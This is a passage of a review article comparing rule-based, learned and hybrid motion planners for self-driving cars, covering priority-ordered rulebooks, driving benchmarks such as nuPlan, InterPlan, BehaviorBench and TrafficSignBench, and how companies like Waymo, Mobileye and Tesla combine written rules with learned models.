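Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy generalized this idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r assigns every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x fully complies and larger for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of all road users.

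A rulebook could measure a violation of a 45 km/h speed limit as the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, it could use the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. When every available option breaks the rule, the planner can still minimise the violation, so rulebooks have no concept of an infeasible situation.

The order is a pre-order, which means that some rules may have equal priority and some pairs may have no defined priority at all. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

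for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, the result is a lexicographic ordering. It works like a dictionary, where the first letter that differs between two words decides their order.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car behind a stationary vehicle. The car can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. Their rulebook ranks getting past the blockage above both lane keeping and clearance, but sets no priority between those two. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, with no preference between them. In a planning test, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did. If a lorry filled the lane, the car couldn't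 squeeze past, so it would cross the boundary.

nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Computing the least serious violation

A rulebook ranks outcomes but doesn't produce a trajectory. Halder and colleagues developed a planner that produces one, using rules written in signal temporal logic and ranked in a strict order. Their example is a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane.

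The planner first measures how badly each candidate trajectory breaks each rule. The usual robustness value ignores how long a violation lasts, so Halder and colleagues combine the size of the violation with its duration.

The planner then rounds each violation to a whole-number level, with 0 for compliance. This prevents trivial differences from deciding the result, such as whether the car is 0.5 or 1 km/h over the limit. In the example, collisions have levels 0 to 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The levels combine into one number:

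cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The worst possible lane level adds 3, which is less than one step of progress adds. The worst progress and lane levels together add 27, which is less than a collision adds. The single number therefore preserves the order of priority, and nobody has to tune the multipliers.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
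| Passes but does not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, goes furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Finally, the planner searches for a trajectory with a low cost. It simulates up to 1,000 random variations of steering and acceleration, shifts toward the better ones and repeats the process with smaller variations. After 20 rounds, it returns the best trajectory it has found.

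Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes from the CommonRoad collection. The standard method, which optimises one rule at a time from the highest-ranked down, took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. The new planner took 0.38 seconds and found nearly identical solutions in the scenes the standard method could solve. Compared with five other search methods applied to the same cost function, it found an equal or better trajectory in 74% to 93% of scenes.

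These results support the method of calculation more than the quality of the driving, because they measure how well the planner minimises its own cost function and come only from simulation. A planning time of 0.38 seconds is also too long for a simulated car that needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) aims for faster planning with ranked rules.

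The planner also simulates only three seconds ahead, while passing the lorry takes eight, so the car could start to pass before the planner has simulated the return to its lane.

The order of the rules matters even more. In the broken-down-vehicle example, progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the car passes. In the list of 12 rules, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last, so the same planner should wait behind the lorry.

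Halder and colleagues recommend that a human safety operator or an automated verification system approve each deliberate rule violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### ScenicRules: testing against ranked rules

Most driving benchmarks combine their criteria into a weighted score. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, instead test whether a driving system respects an order of priority. They collected 19 rules from earlier research and sorted them into groups, because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Their default order, from the top, is:

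1. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. Road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. Safety-enhancing rules
4. Social interpretability, meaning that others can predict what the car will do
5. Precautionary measures
6. Progress and passenger comfort

Chang and colleagues chose this order themselves and call it a reference baseline that users can change. For example, an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road compliance. Under the default order, an ordinary car should stay behind the lorry, because being on the wrong side of the road is worse than making no progress.

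To grade a drive, the benchmark gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. The drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. In an example with four rules, the weights are 2³, 2², 2⁰ and 2⁰, since the last two have equal priority. A car that hits something and passes too close on the right breaks the first rule and one of the last two, so its error value is 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking all three lower rules without a collision gives only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

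The doubling ensures that no number of minor violations can outweigh a more important one. But the error value doesn't reflect severity, so a slight touch and a high-speed crash both add 8. The benchmark records the severity of each violation separately.

Chang and colleagues tested two driving programs in the MetaDrive simulator, one that followed a given trajectory using simple hand-written control and one trained by reinforcement learning. The tests included 200 common traffic scenes and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, each with 30 variations. In the table, the average error runs from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

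| Scenes | Rule-based: drives with a violation | Learned: drives with a violation | Rule-based: average error | Learned: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

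The learned program broke rules more often in common scenes, but its average error in near-accidents was about half that of the rule-based program or less. The violation rates are high partly because breaking any one rule counts as a violation, and because the test program deliberately searched for variations that cause trouble. Both driving programs were also basic, and neither planned with this order of priority. The results therefore show that the benchmark can expose violations, but we can't infer much from them about how a good hybrid system would do.

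### Do people agree with the hierarchy?

To compare a rule hierarchy with human judgement, Helou and colleagues showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. All of them had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing these data.

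The rulebook's ranking matched the overall human preference in 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it set no priority between leaving space on the left and on the right. Chang and colleagues later tested their own hierarchy on the same data.

| Method | Agreement with the overall preference |
|---|---|
| Expert rulebook, with a small learned model for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
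| Logistic regression (a learned weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| ScenicRules default order | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest (a vote among learned decision trees) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. A hand-written order matches people's choices about as well as models trained on those choices, and it is much easier to explain.

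People also disagree with each other. In 180 pairs, the majority was no larger than 60%, and the expert rulebook with its learned supplement matched the majority's choice only 57% of the time. In 763 other pairs, more than 90% of people made the same choice. The rulebook still differed from them in about 13% of those pairs, which is harder to attribute to noise.

In one such case, which resembles the lorry example, a car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or move slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked moving onto the wrong side as worse, however slight the violation, but all 14 participants preferred it. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-priority rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. This threshold is similar to the levels that Halder and colleagues use.

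Responsibility seems to matter too. In a scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, Chang and colleagues' default order favoured an evasive lane change, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

Chang and colleagues then searched for the best order of rule groups for each scene, keeping the safety-critical rules at the top, and agreement rose to 86%. They chose these orders using the same judgements they used to measure agreement, so agreement would probably be lower on new scenes. Reordering the groups can't fix the remaining 14% of pairs, some of which probably need better measures of severity or additional rules.

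The study used only sunny scenes with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the videos didn't always show whether a collision had occurred. Participants judged what was reasonable, which may differ from what is legal.

### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They would leave less important matters to manufacturers.

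In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead and move slowly toward the car, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to brake. If collisions that are the car's fault rank as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second ranking spares a driver who was in the correct lane, but it also reduces the manufacturer's liability. Because the manufacturer has a financial interest in the answer, it shouldn't make that choice alone.

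Public opinion data can help with details, such as how much space to leave beside a parked car, but they are a poor basis for the rules at the top of the hierarchy. In one comparison, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and 29 of 34 people considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The random forest and the logistic regression, both trained on such judgements, chose hitting the pedestrian, a mistake that a fixed rule putting people first would prevent.

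Some priorities already exist in law, such as the duty to yield to an ambulance. Engineers need to encode these correctly, not choose them.

### Human custom or strict law?

Supporters of copying human norms argue that a car that follows every rule literally can be a nuisance or even a danger. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts said a self-driving car should overtake a cyclist even if that means crossing a double yellow line. They thought staying behind could confuse and frustrate other drivers and create safety problems. Manas and colleagues add that aggressive drivers may exploit a strictly obedient car. At a four-way stop, a car that never edges forward might wait forever.

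The case for strict legality rests partly on responsibility. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that a human driver can weigh the time saved against the risk of a crash, the chance of getting caught and the likely fine. In a self-driving car, no driver is liable for that decision. A manufacturer could include the British penalty of £100 for ignoring a traffic sign in a weighted sum, and its cars would then ignore signs whenever the time saved seemed worth more. A software update can repeat that decision across a whole fleet, affecting far more junctions than one driver would.

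Following the law strictly is the better default where the law is clear and a safe, lawful option exists. Saving a few seconds is a weak reason to break a rule. Custom is more useful where the law leaves room for judgement, such as how firmly to claim a gap when merging. The experts' argument about the cyclist is strongest when waiting creates a real hazard, and the car should have to confirm that hazard before it crosses the line.

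For the stopped lorry, legislators could write an exception with conditions that software can check: the vehicle has been stationary for a stated time, the road is clear for the full distance of the pass, and the car returns to its lane as soon as it safely can. Software of the kind Manas and colleagues describe could then record why the car was allowed to cross. If no exception applies and nobody is in danger, the car should wait and ask a human operator for approval.

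## Do hybrid systems drive better than purely learned ones?

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list learned planners from 2021 to 2023 that score between 50 and 72 on nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenes, while the plain Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scores 77. Adding a learned component to PDM-Closed did not improve its score, which was 92.11 with the component and 92.12 with the rules alone.

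Learned planners have improved a lot since then. Le Large and colleagues compiled the following scores for their Mosaic paper of April 2026. The other cars respond using IDM in the reactive test and repeat their recorded movements in the replay test.

| Planner | Type | Reactive | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 82.38 | 89.87 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation learning | 85.37 | 91.21 |
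| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 92.84 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 92.90 | 94.26 |
| FlowDrive, hybrid version | Hybrid | 92.96 | 94.81 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.18 | 95.56 |

In reactive traffic, adding rules raised Diffusion Planner's score by 10.5 points and FlowDrive's by 7.6. But the resulting hybrids beat PDM-Closed, which has no learned part, by less than a point, and Mosaic beat it by about two. So on ordinary scenes, rules alone achieve most of a hybrid's score. The reactive test may also favour PDM-Closed a little, because the planner and the test's simulated traffic both use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

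Learning contributes more on hard scenes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists reactive scores on Test14-hard of 69.2 for the learned Diffusion Planner, 75.2 for the rule-based PDM-Closed, and 82.0 for a hybrid, Diffusion Planner with refinement. Test14-hard consists of scenes that PDM-Closed handles badly, so it exaggerates the hybrid's lead over PDM-Closed. The hybrid's lead of almost 13 points over Diffusion Planner alone is more convincing.

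Three newer imitation-based planners still score well below PDM-Closed. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports a gain of 4.73 points over Diffusion Planner on the standard reactive test, which puts it at about 87. The planner in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) scores 84.05. The rule-aligned diffusion planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) collides less than Diffusion Planner but also makes less progress, so its total score is slightly lower, at 81.37 compared with 82.70.

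### The self-play planner

GIGAFLOW, Apple's self-play planner, is the strongest counterexample. It uses no verifier or rule-based post-processing, yet its score of 93.8 is only 0.4 points below Mosaic's. It had 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenes, while Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions. On Longest6, a set of long routes in the CARLA simulator, GIGAFLOW scored 92, compared with 83 for the best hand-designed expert. DriveZero's teacher, also trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, averages 93.0 on nuPlan.

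The large gap in the table is therefore between hybrids and planners trained by imitation. Planners trained in a closed loop drive almost as well as the best hybrids, probably because their training includes the consequences of their own errors.

But GIGAFLOW is not free of explicit driving knowledge, because its developers wrote some of it into the reward.

| Rule or convention | How GIGAFLOW's training treats it |
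|---|---|
| Collisions | Penalty that grows with speed |
| Leaving the road | Penalty |
| Red lights | Penalty for crossing the stop line |
| Driving against traffic | Penalty based on the car's angle to the lane |
| Lane position | Small reward for staying near the centre |
| Comfort | Penalty above 3 m/s² of acceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk |
| Speed | No penalty, but the simulator caps each car's speed |
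| Stop signs | The main text mentions a penalty, but the reward formula covers only red lights |
| Right of way, following distance, solid lines | No term |

The developers also had to set the planner's priorities. In the long simulated drives, a car loses 1 point for running a red light, the same amount it gains for reaching a waypoint. It loses 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s. During training, each car gets its own random weights for these priorities, so some are penalized very little for running red lights, and engineers can adjust how readily the finished planner runs them without retraining it. The developers limited red lights to 10 seconds in training so that a car with a high penalty would never gain by running one.

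GIGAFLOW is therefore good evidence that a car can drive well in simulation without checking rules as it drives, but weak evidence that developers can do without written rules altogether. The reward doesn't cover right of way or following distance, though, and the planner seems to have learned workable versions of both from the penalty for crashing.

The result has also been hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method with much smaller models and scored at most 23 on Longest6. They tested on CARLA maps that were unfamiliar to their models, while GIGAFLOW had trained on variants of CARLA's maps, which may explain part of the gap. GIGAFLOW is closed-source, so outsiders can't test it on the newer benchmarks.

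### Unfamiliar scenes

High scores in ordinary traffic are weak evidence of how well a planner handles rare situations. Hallgarten and colleagues' InterPlan benchmark adds obstacles, jaywalkers and heavier traffic to nuPlan, with eight types of scene and ten scenes of each type. Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic and its two planners on InterPlan in reactive traffic, using the same verifier for all three.

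| Type of scene | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive, hybrid | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.12 | 17.85 | 17.85 |
| Overtake a parked vehicle | 9.19 | 26.63 | 26.85 |
| Avoid crashed cars | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.80 |
| Low traffic density | 62.26 | 68.02 | 65.08 |
| Medium traffic density | 61.20 | 41.00 | 62.01 |
| High traffic density | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| Nudge around a parked vehicle | 73.76 | 82.40 | 81.51 |
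| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |
| All 80 scenes | 42.68 | 44.05 | 54.10 |

Mosaic leads the better planner by 10 points, much more than it does on ordinary scenes. The rules help most in dense traffic, where FlowDrive is weak, and FlowDrive helps most with parked vehicles and pedestrians. Assigning the better planner to each type of scene in advance would give an average of about 49.6. Mosaic gains the rest of its lead by switching planners during a scene, and nearly all of that gain comes from the scenes with crashed cars. Its score of 29.8 there requires some success in at least three of the ten scenes, so the result depends on a small number of drives.

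In construction zones, all three planners score about 18. Mosaic can only choose among the trajectories the other two propose, and probably neither proposes a good way through, so combining them doesn't help.

Better rules can raise a planner's InterPlan score more than adding a learned planner does. RAD, the mostly rule-based planner by Ghosh and colleagues, scored 30 points higher than PDM-Closed, while Mosaic, which combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner, scored about 11 points higher. A hybrid may therefore beat an older rule-based planner because that planner's rules are weak.

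The purely learned planners do worse on InterPlan. FlowDrive without rules scores 36.96, Diffusion Planner 24.71 and ExecDiffuser 38.35. Le Large and colleagues' comparison has no InterPlan score for GIGAFLOW, the most interesting competitor.

### Traffic that behaves differently

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can nearly solve the standard nuPlan test by following its lane and checking for collisions. They also object that almost every benchmark uses IDM to control the other cars, which makes traffic predictable and cooperative. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, which appeared in May 2026, changes both the scenes and the traffic.

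The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded drives in US cities. One set contains 1,000 random scenes. The other contains the 1,000 with the highest interactivity score:

interactivity = λ × Σ weight × min(measurement / threshold, 1)

The largest weight, 0.30, goes to the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the car's path. Time spent within three seconds of a collision has a weight of 0.20. Changes in speed and steering near other road users have weights of 0.15 each, and the number of nearby road users and the distance to the goal have weights of 0.10 each. λ is 1 if the car has to turn or change lane to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

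Each planner drives in eight kinds of traffic. In four of them, the other cars follow IDM, repeat their recorded movements, use SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic, or use a planner trained by self-play. In the other four, a second self-play model with adjustable reward weights drives the cars aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of these styles.

The score for a drive is:

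score = 100 × S × (0.2·C + 0.5·A + 0.3·M)

S is 1 if the car reaches its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. C measures comfort, A measures how often the car points along its lane, and M measures how close it stays to the middle of the lane. A successful drive with C = 0.5, A = 0.9 and M = 0.8 scores 79.

The benchmark's purely learned planner is called PPO, after its training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. It learned by self-play with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties only for collisions and leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid, PDM+PPO, which works as follows:

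1. PDM-Closed generates and scores its 15 proposals.
2. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
3. If all score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, the program takes the eight actions that PPO rates as most likely.
4. It simulates each of these for one second and chooses the one with the best score.

The following table averages the published results over all eight kinds of traffic.

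| Planner | Score, interactive scenes | Reached goal | At-fault collisions | Score, random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 16.4 | 16.7% | 1.7% | 54.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 26.1 | 27.0% | 1.3% | 61.9 |
| SMART | 31.7 | 39.1% | 8.2% | 46.8 |
| PPO | 50.2 | 83.8% | 5.5% | 59.1 |
| PDM+PPO | 54.1 | 74.0% | 2.9% | 67.1 |

(The middle two columns refer to the interactive scenes.)

PDM+PPO has the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. In interactive scenes, it causes about half as many collisions as PPO but reaches its goal less often in all eight kinds of traffic. It scores higher because it drives more smoothly and stays closer to its lane. PPO's reward covered neither. So whether the hybrid drives better depends on how much a missed goal matters compared with a collision. For a car with passengers, halving the collisions seems worth the delay, though a 2.9% collision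 rate is still far too high for a real road.

The choice of learned planner also favours the hybrid. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another self-play model with added reward terms for comfort and lane keeping, but their main comparison doesn't include it as a planner. That model might have scored closer to the hybrid.

PPO depended heavily on the traffic it had trained with. In interactive scenes, it caused collisions in 0.5% of drives among copies of itself, 4.0% among IDM cars and 21.2% among cars replaying recorded motion. Recorded cars never make room, so any planner that relies on cooperation will hit some of them. Among recorded cars, PDM+PPO still collided in 14.6% of drives, while PDM-Closed collided in 3.1% but reached its goal in only about a fifth.

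The hybrid's advantage over the better of its two components largely disappears on the older benchmarks. On nuPlan, the hybrid (PDM+PPO) scored 92.49, PDM-Closed 92.13 and PPO 67.24. On InterPlan, the hybrid scored 43.24, PDM-Closed 41.68 and PPO 42.10. Simulation in nuPlan is too slow to test eight actions at each step, so the hybrid used only PPO's most likely action there.

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded movements, so it tests how planners deal with other drivers but not whether they obey traffic laws.

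### Obeying traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench*, from September 2026, directly tests whether planners obey traffic signs. It places the signs from the Russian traffic code on road layouts from real maps of Moscow. Its scenes are designed so that a planner that ignores the sign will probably break the rule. For example, the shortest route to the destination may run through a street with a no-entry sign, or a line of cars may set off just as the tested car approaches a priority sign.

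The 5,800 test scenes cover 29 types. A drive counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| CaRL | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| CaRL with rule constraints | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
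| PlanT-2 with rule constraints | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| PlanT-2 retrained on lawful examples | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |

The standard planners have very low success rates, but these are not a fair measure of what learning can achieve, because the planners had no explicit access to the rules. IDM, which is entirely hand-written, fails almost as often as the learned planners because its formula covers following distance but not signs.

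A more useful comparison is between two versions of PlanT-2, a planner that learned by imitation. One has constraints applied while it drives and succeeds in 67.3% of cases. The other drives without constraints, but was given inputs for the signs and retrained on 29,462 successful drives by rule-constrained planners. It succeeds in 72.3% of cases. The retrained version does better at obstacles and routing, perhaps because it learned complete manoeuvres, while a constraint mainly prevents wrong ones. The constrained version does much better at priority, where the car must respond to other drivers.

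The retrained model uses the signs. When the developers removed the signs' identities from its input, its success rate on a sample of scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. When it failed with the identities included, it usually obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. This happened in 24.7% of drives, while it violated the sign in only 3.4%.

So a learned planner can obey signs without a run-time check, at least in simulation, but this one learned from examples generated by written rules. The experiment did not include a model trained on ordinary human driving with the signs visible, which would have tested learning without those rules. Most scenes also test only one rule at a time.

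### Can the scores be trusted?

Hybrid planners often choose trajectories using nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade them. Mosaic does this on nuPlan, and PDM+PPO scores its eight simulated actions with BehaviorBench's own formula. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* even tunes its planners' weights on 84 nuPlan training scenes to maximise the official score.

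A planner that already optimises the benchmark's preferences has an advantage over one that doesn't, even if those preferences are poor. This isn't cheating, because the planner still has to predict what other road users will do, while the benchmark scores what actually happens. Mosaic also doesn't depend on exact weights. The advantage makes GIGAFLOW's result more impressive, because its reward differs from nuPlan's formula and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not train it on nuPlan scenes.

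Training a learned planner on a score can cause the same problem. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares two versions of Plan-R1, one trained by imitation and one refined by reinforcement learning. The refined version scored higher on nuPlan and made more progress, but its peak jerk (the fastest change in acceleration) was also higher.

In the reactive test, a simulated car that repeats the recorded human driving scores 80.32, nearly 14 points below Mosaic. This doesn't mean that Mosaic drives better than a person, because the other cars no longer move as they did in the recording and the replayed car can't respond to them. In the replay test, where the other cars do repeat their recorded movements, the human driving scores 93.53. Mosaic still scores two points higher, but at this level the difference may partly reflect the scoring formula's thresholds and errors in the recorded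 data. On InterPlan, the replayed human driving scores only 14.76, because the recorded driver never saw the added obstacles.

Differences of less than a point between the top nuPlan scores mean very little. Flaws in the benchmark caused most of Mosaic's remaining collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine of GIGAFLOW's 15 collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise.

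NuPlan also can't show which planner obeys traffic laws better, because it doesn't account for red lights. Newer work often has the same gap. *GRID-Planner* (2026) trains a planner with rule-based rewards and measures collisions, lane deviation and jerk, but leaves out red-light violations because data on traffic signals are limited. In *TrafficSignBench*, planners' general driving scores had a weak negative rank correlation with their success at obeying signs (−0.20, across nine planners). Collision rates correlated much more strongly with that success (−0.93), but were almost no help in predicting whether planners obeyed routing signs.

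### Could more data replace the rules?

Part of the case for pure learning is that purely learned planners may catch up with hybrids as they get more data, even if hybrids drive better today.

GIGAFLOW provides the best evidence for this. At several stages of training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it on a motorway where an obstruction forces all lanes to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion they could merge, but those in the far lane usually failed. After 100 billion, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got through. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a fast simulator that draws vehicles as simple boxes, so that image-based models can also train on a large scale.

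But more training doesn't always help. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained their planners for 100 billion steps. Collisions among copies of the planner fell to nearly zero, but collisions with IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. Adding written terms to make the reward more detailed widened this gap.

The variety of the training traffic probably explains much of the difference. GIGAFLOW's random reward weights produce cautious, reckless and impatient drivers. In addition, up to 5% of the cars are occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake without warning. GIGAFLOW also trained for ten times as many steps, so these results can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. Sisask and colleagues see larger-scale training and explicit alignment with the traffic code as complementary. They add that some rules are hard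 to turn into rewards. For example, they have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded at a stop line.

All of this evidence concerns practice in simulation, so it doesn't show how a planner improves with more hours of recorded human driving, which matters most to companies with large fleets. SafetyNet gives limited evidence on this, because its rule-based checks made up for a shortage of recordings, at least in avoiding collisions.

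The missing experiment is to train one planner on increasing amounts of data and test every version with and without the same rule-based layer. The tests should cover unfamiliar scenes and compliance with traffic law, and use a score that the layer doesn't optimise. If the benefit of the rules shrank towards zero as the data grew, that would support the case for pure learning, while a constant benefit would mean that more data is no substitute for the rules.

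Each existing comparison uses a single amount of training. FlowDrive, the better of the two imitation planners, gained less from rules than Diffusion Planner did, as one would expect if learning gradually made rules unnecessary. But two planners with different post-processing can't establish a trend, and a planner with a higher starting score has less room to improve. Adding Mosaic's verifier to GIGAFLOW at several stages of training would be a much better test. It would need no new recordings, but only Apple has the model.

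## What do companies deploy, and what do regulators require?

Nobody outside the companies can add or remove rules in a commercial driving system and rerun the test, as researchers can with a nuPlan planner. The public has to rely on developers' descriptions of their own designs, regulators' records of what went wrong, and the evidence that new laws require.

Hybrids seem to be the usual choice. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, a partner at the consultancy PwC said most development now combines rules, which handle safety limits, with an end-to-end model, which judges the situation (日経ビジネス電子版, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). But these companies differ in how much driving knowledge they write down and in what happens when the rules and the model disagree.

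| Developer | Learned part | Written part | Last word | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A few large models that turn sensor data into driving decisions | Maps, physical limits, traffic laws | A separate validation layer | Which laws the layer checks, and how |
| Mobileye | Perception and parts of planning | RSS and the links between components | A safety check based on RSS | The RSS values in each car |
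| NVIDIA | Alpamayo, a reasoning-based planner | Parts of a conventional planner | An arbitration layer | How the layer compares trajectories |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to control | Little, by its own account | The human driver, in FSD (Supervised) | Whether anything checks the network's output |
| Wayve | One model for many cars and countries | Little, by its own account | The human driver, in driver assistance | What checks surround the model |

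### Designs with a separate layer

Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for green lights, with a few large models. The company wants to learn what matters from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors". It still uses detailed maps as one more input alongside the car's cameras, radar and laser sensors.

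Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end design because engineers can't easily trace how such a network reaches a decision. A separate system in the car therefore checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo's validation layer sounds like SafetyNet, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. An engineer can read a written limit on braking, but perhaps not a learned judgement about whether the car yielded properly. Waymo doesn't explain which conditions are written and which are learned, how often the layer rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection.

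Waymo also runs an AI "Critic" on recorded and simulated drives. It looks for bad driving, including traffic violations, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, combines a conventional planner with a reasoning-based one. The reasoning-based model, Alpamayo 2 Super, from August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car. Each planner produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks one, much as Mosaic does. The summit report doesn't give the layer's criteria, so it's unclear how much protection the layer provides. Ranking trajectories by progress and comfort gives much weaker protection than rejecting unlawful ones.

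Mobileye's leaders, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argued in 2024 against learning everything from recordings. They said that imitation favours what is common in the data over what is correct but rare, so a system can learn bad habits such as rolling through stop signs. Mobileye therefore connects learned components through explicit descriptions of the scene and uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to limit what the car may do.

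### The case for mostly learned driving

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving software, explained why the company uses a single network. He argued that everyday driving involves many small value judgements that are hard to code. If a large puddle covers the lane, for example, the car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on how deep the water looks, how far ahead the road is visible and what traffic is approaching. People make this choice without a formula, and a network can learn from how they drive.

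Elluswamy also objects to the boundaries between modules. If a planner receives only a list of objects, the list may include birds beside the road but not whether they are about to cross. In a single network, training adjusts everything from the steering command back to the camera image, so the network can keep whatever details matter. Its response time is predictable, and it can improve with more data without engineers writing more special cases. Elluswamy also disputes that it must be a black box, since Tesla also trains it to produce outputs people can inspect, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space.

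Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, argues mainly that learned models are easier to scale. Detailed maps and hand-written rules tie a system to the places where its engineers have worked, so every new city requires more work. A model trained on varied driving can apply its general skill in a new country and learn local customs from local data. Carmakers can also adapt it to cars with different sensors. The German motorway project suggests how much labour this might save.

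At the Japanese summit, Turing, a smaller company, showed a minivan driving in Tokyo without human intervention, using a single model that turns camera images into control commands. It also showed the car on snowy roads in Nagano, and drives in places for which the model had received no extra training. Turing chose these demonstrations, so they show that such driving is possible but not how often it fails.

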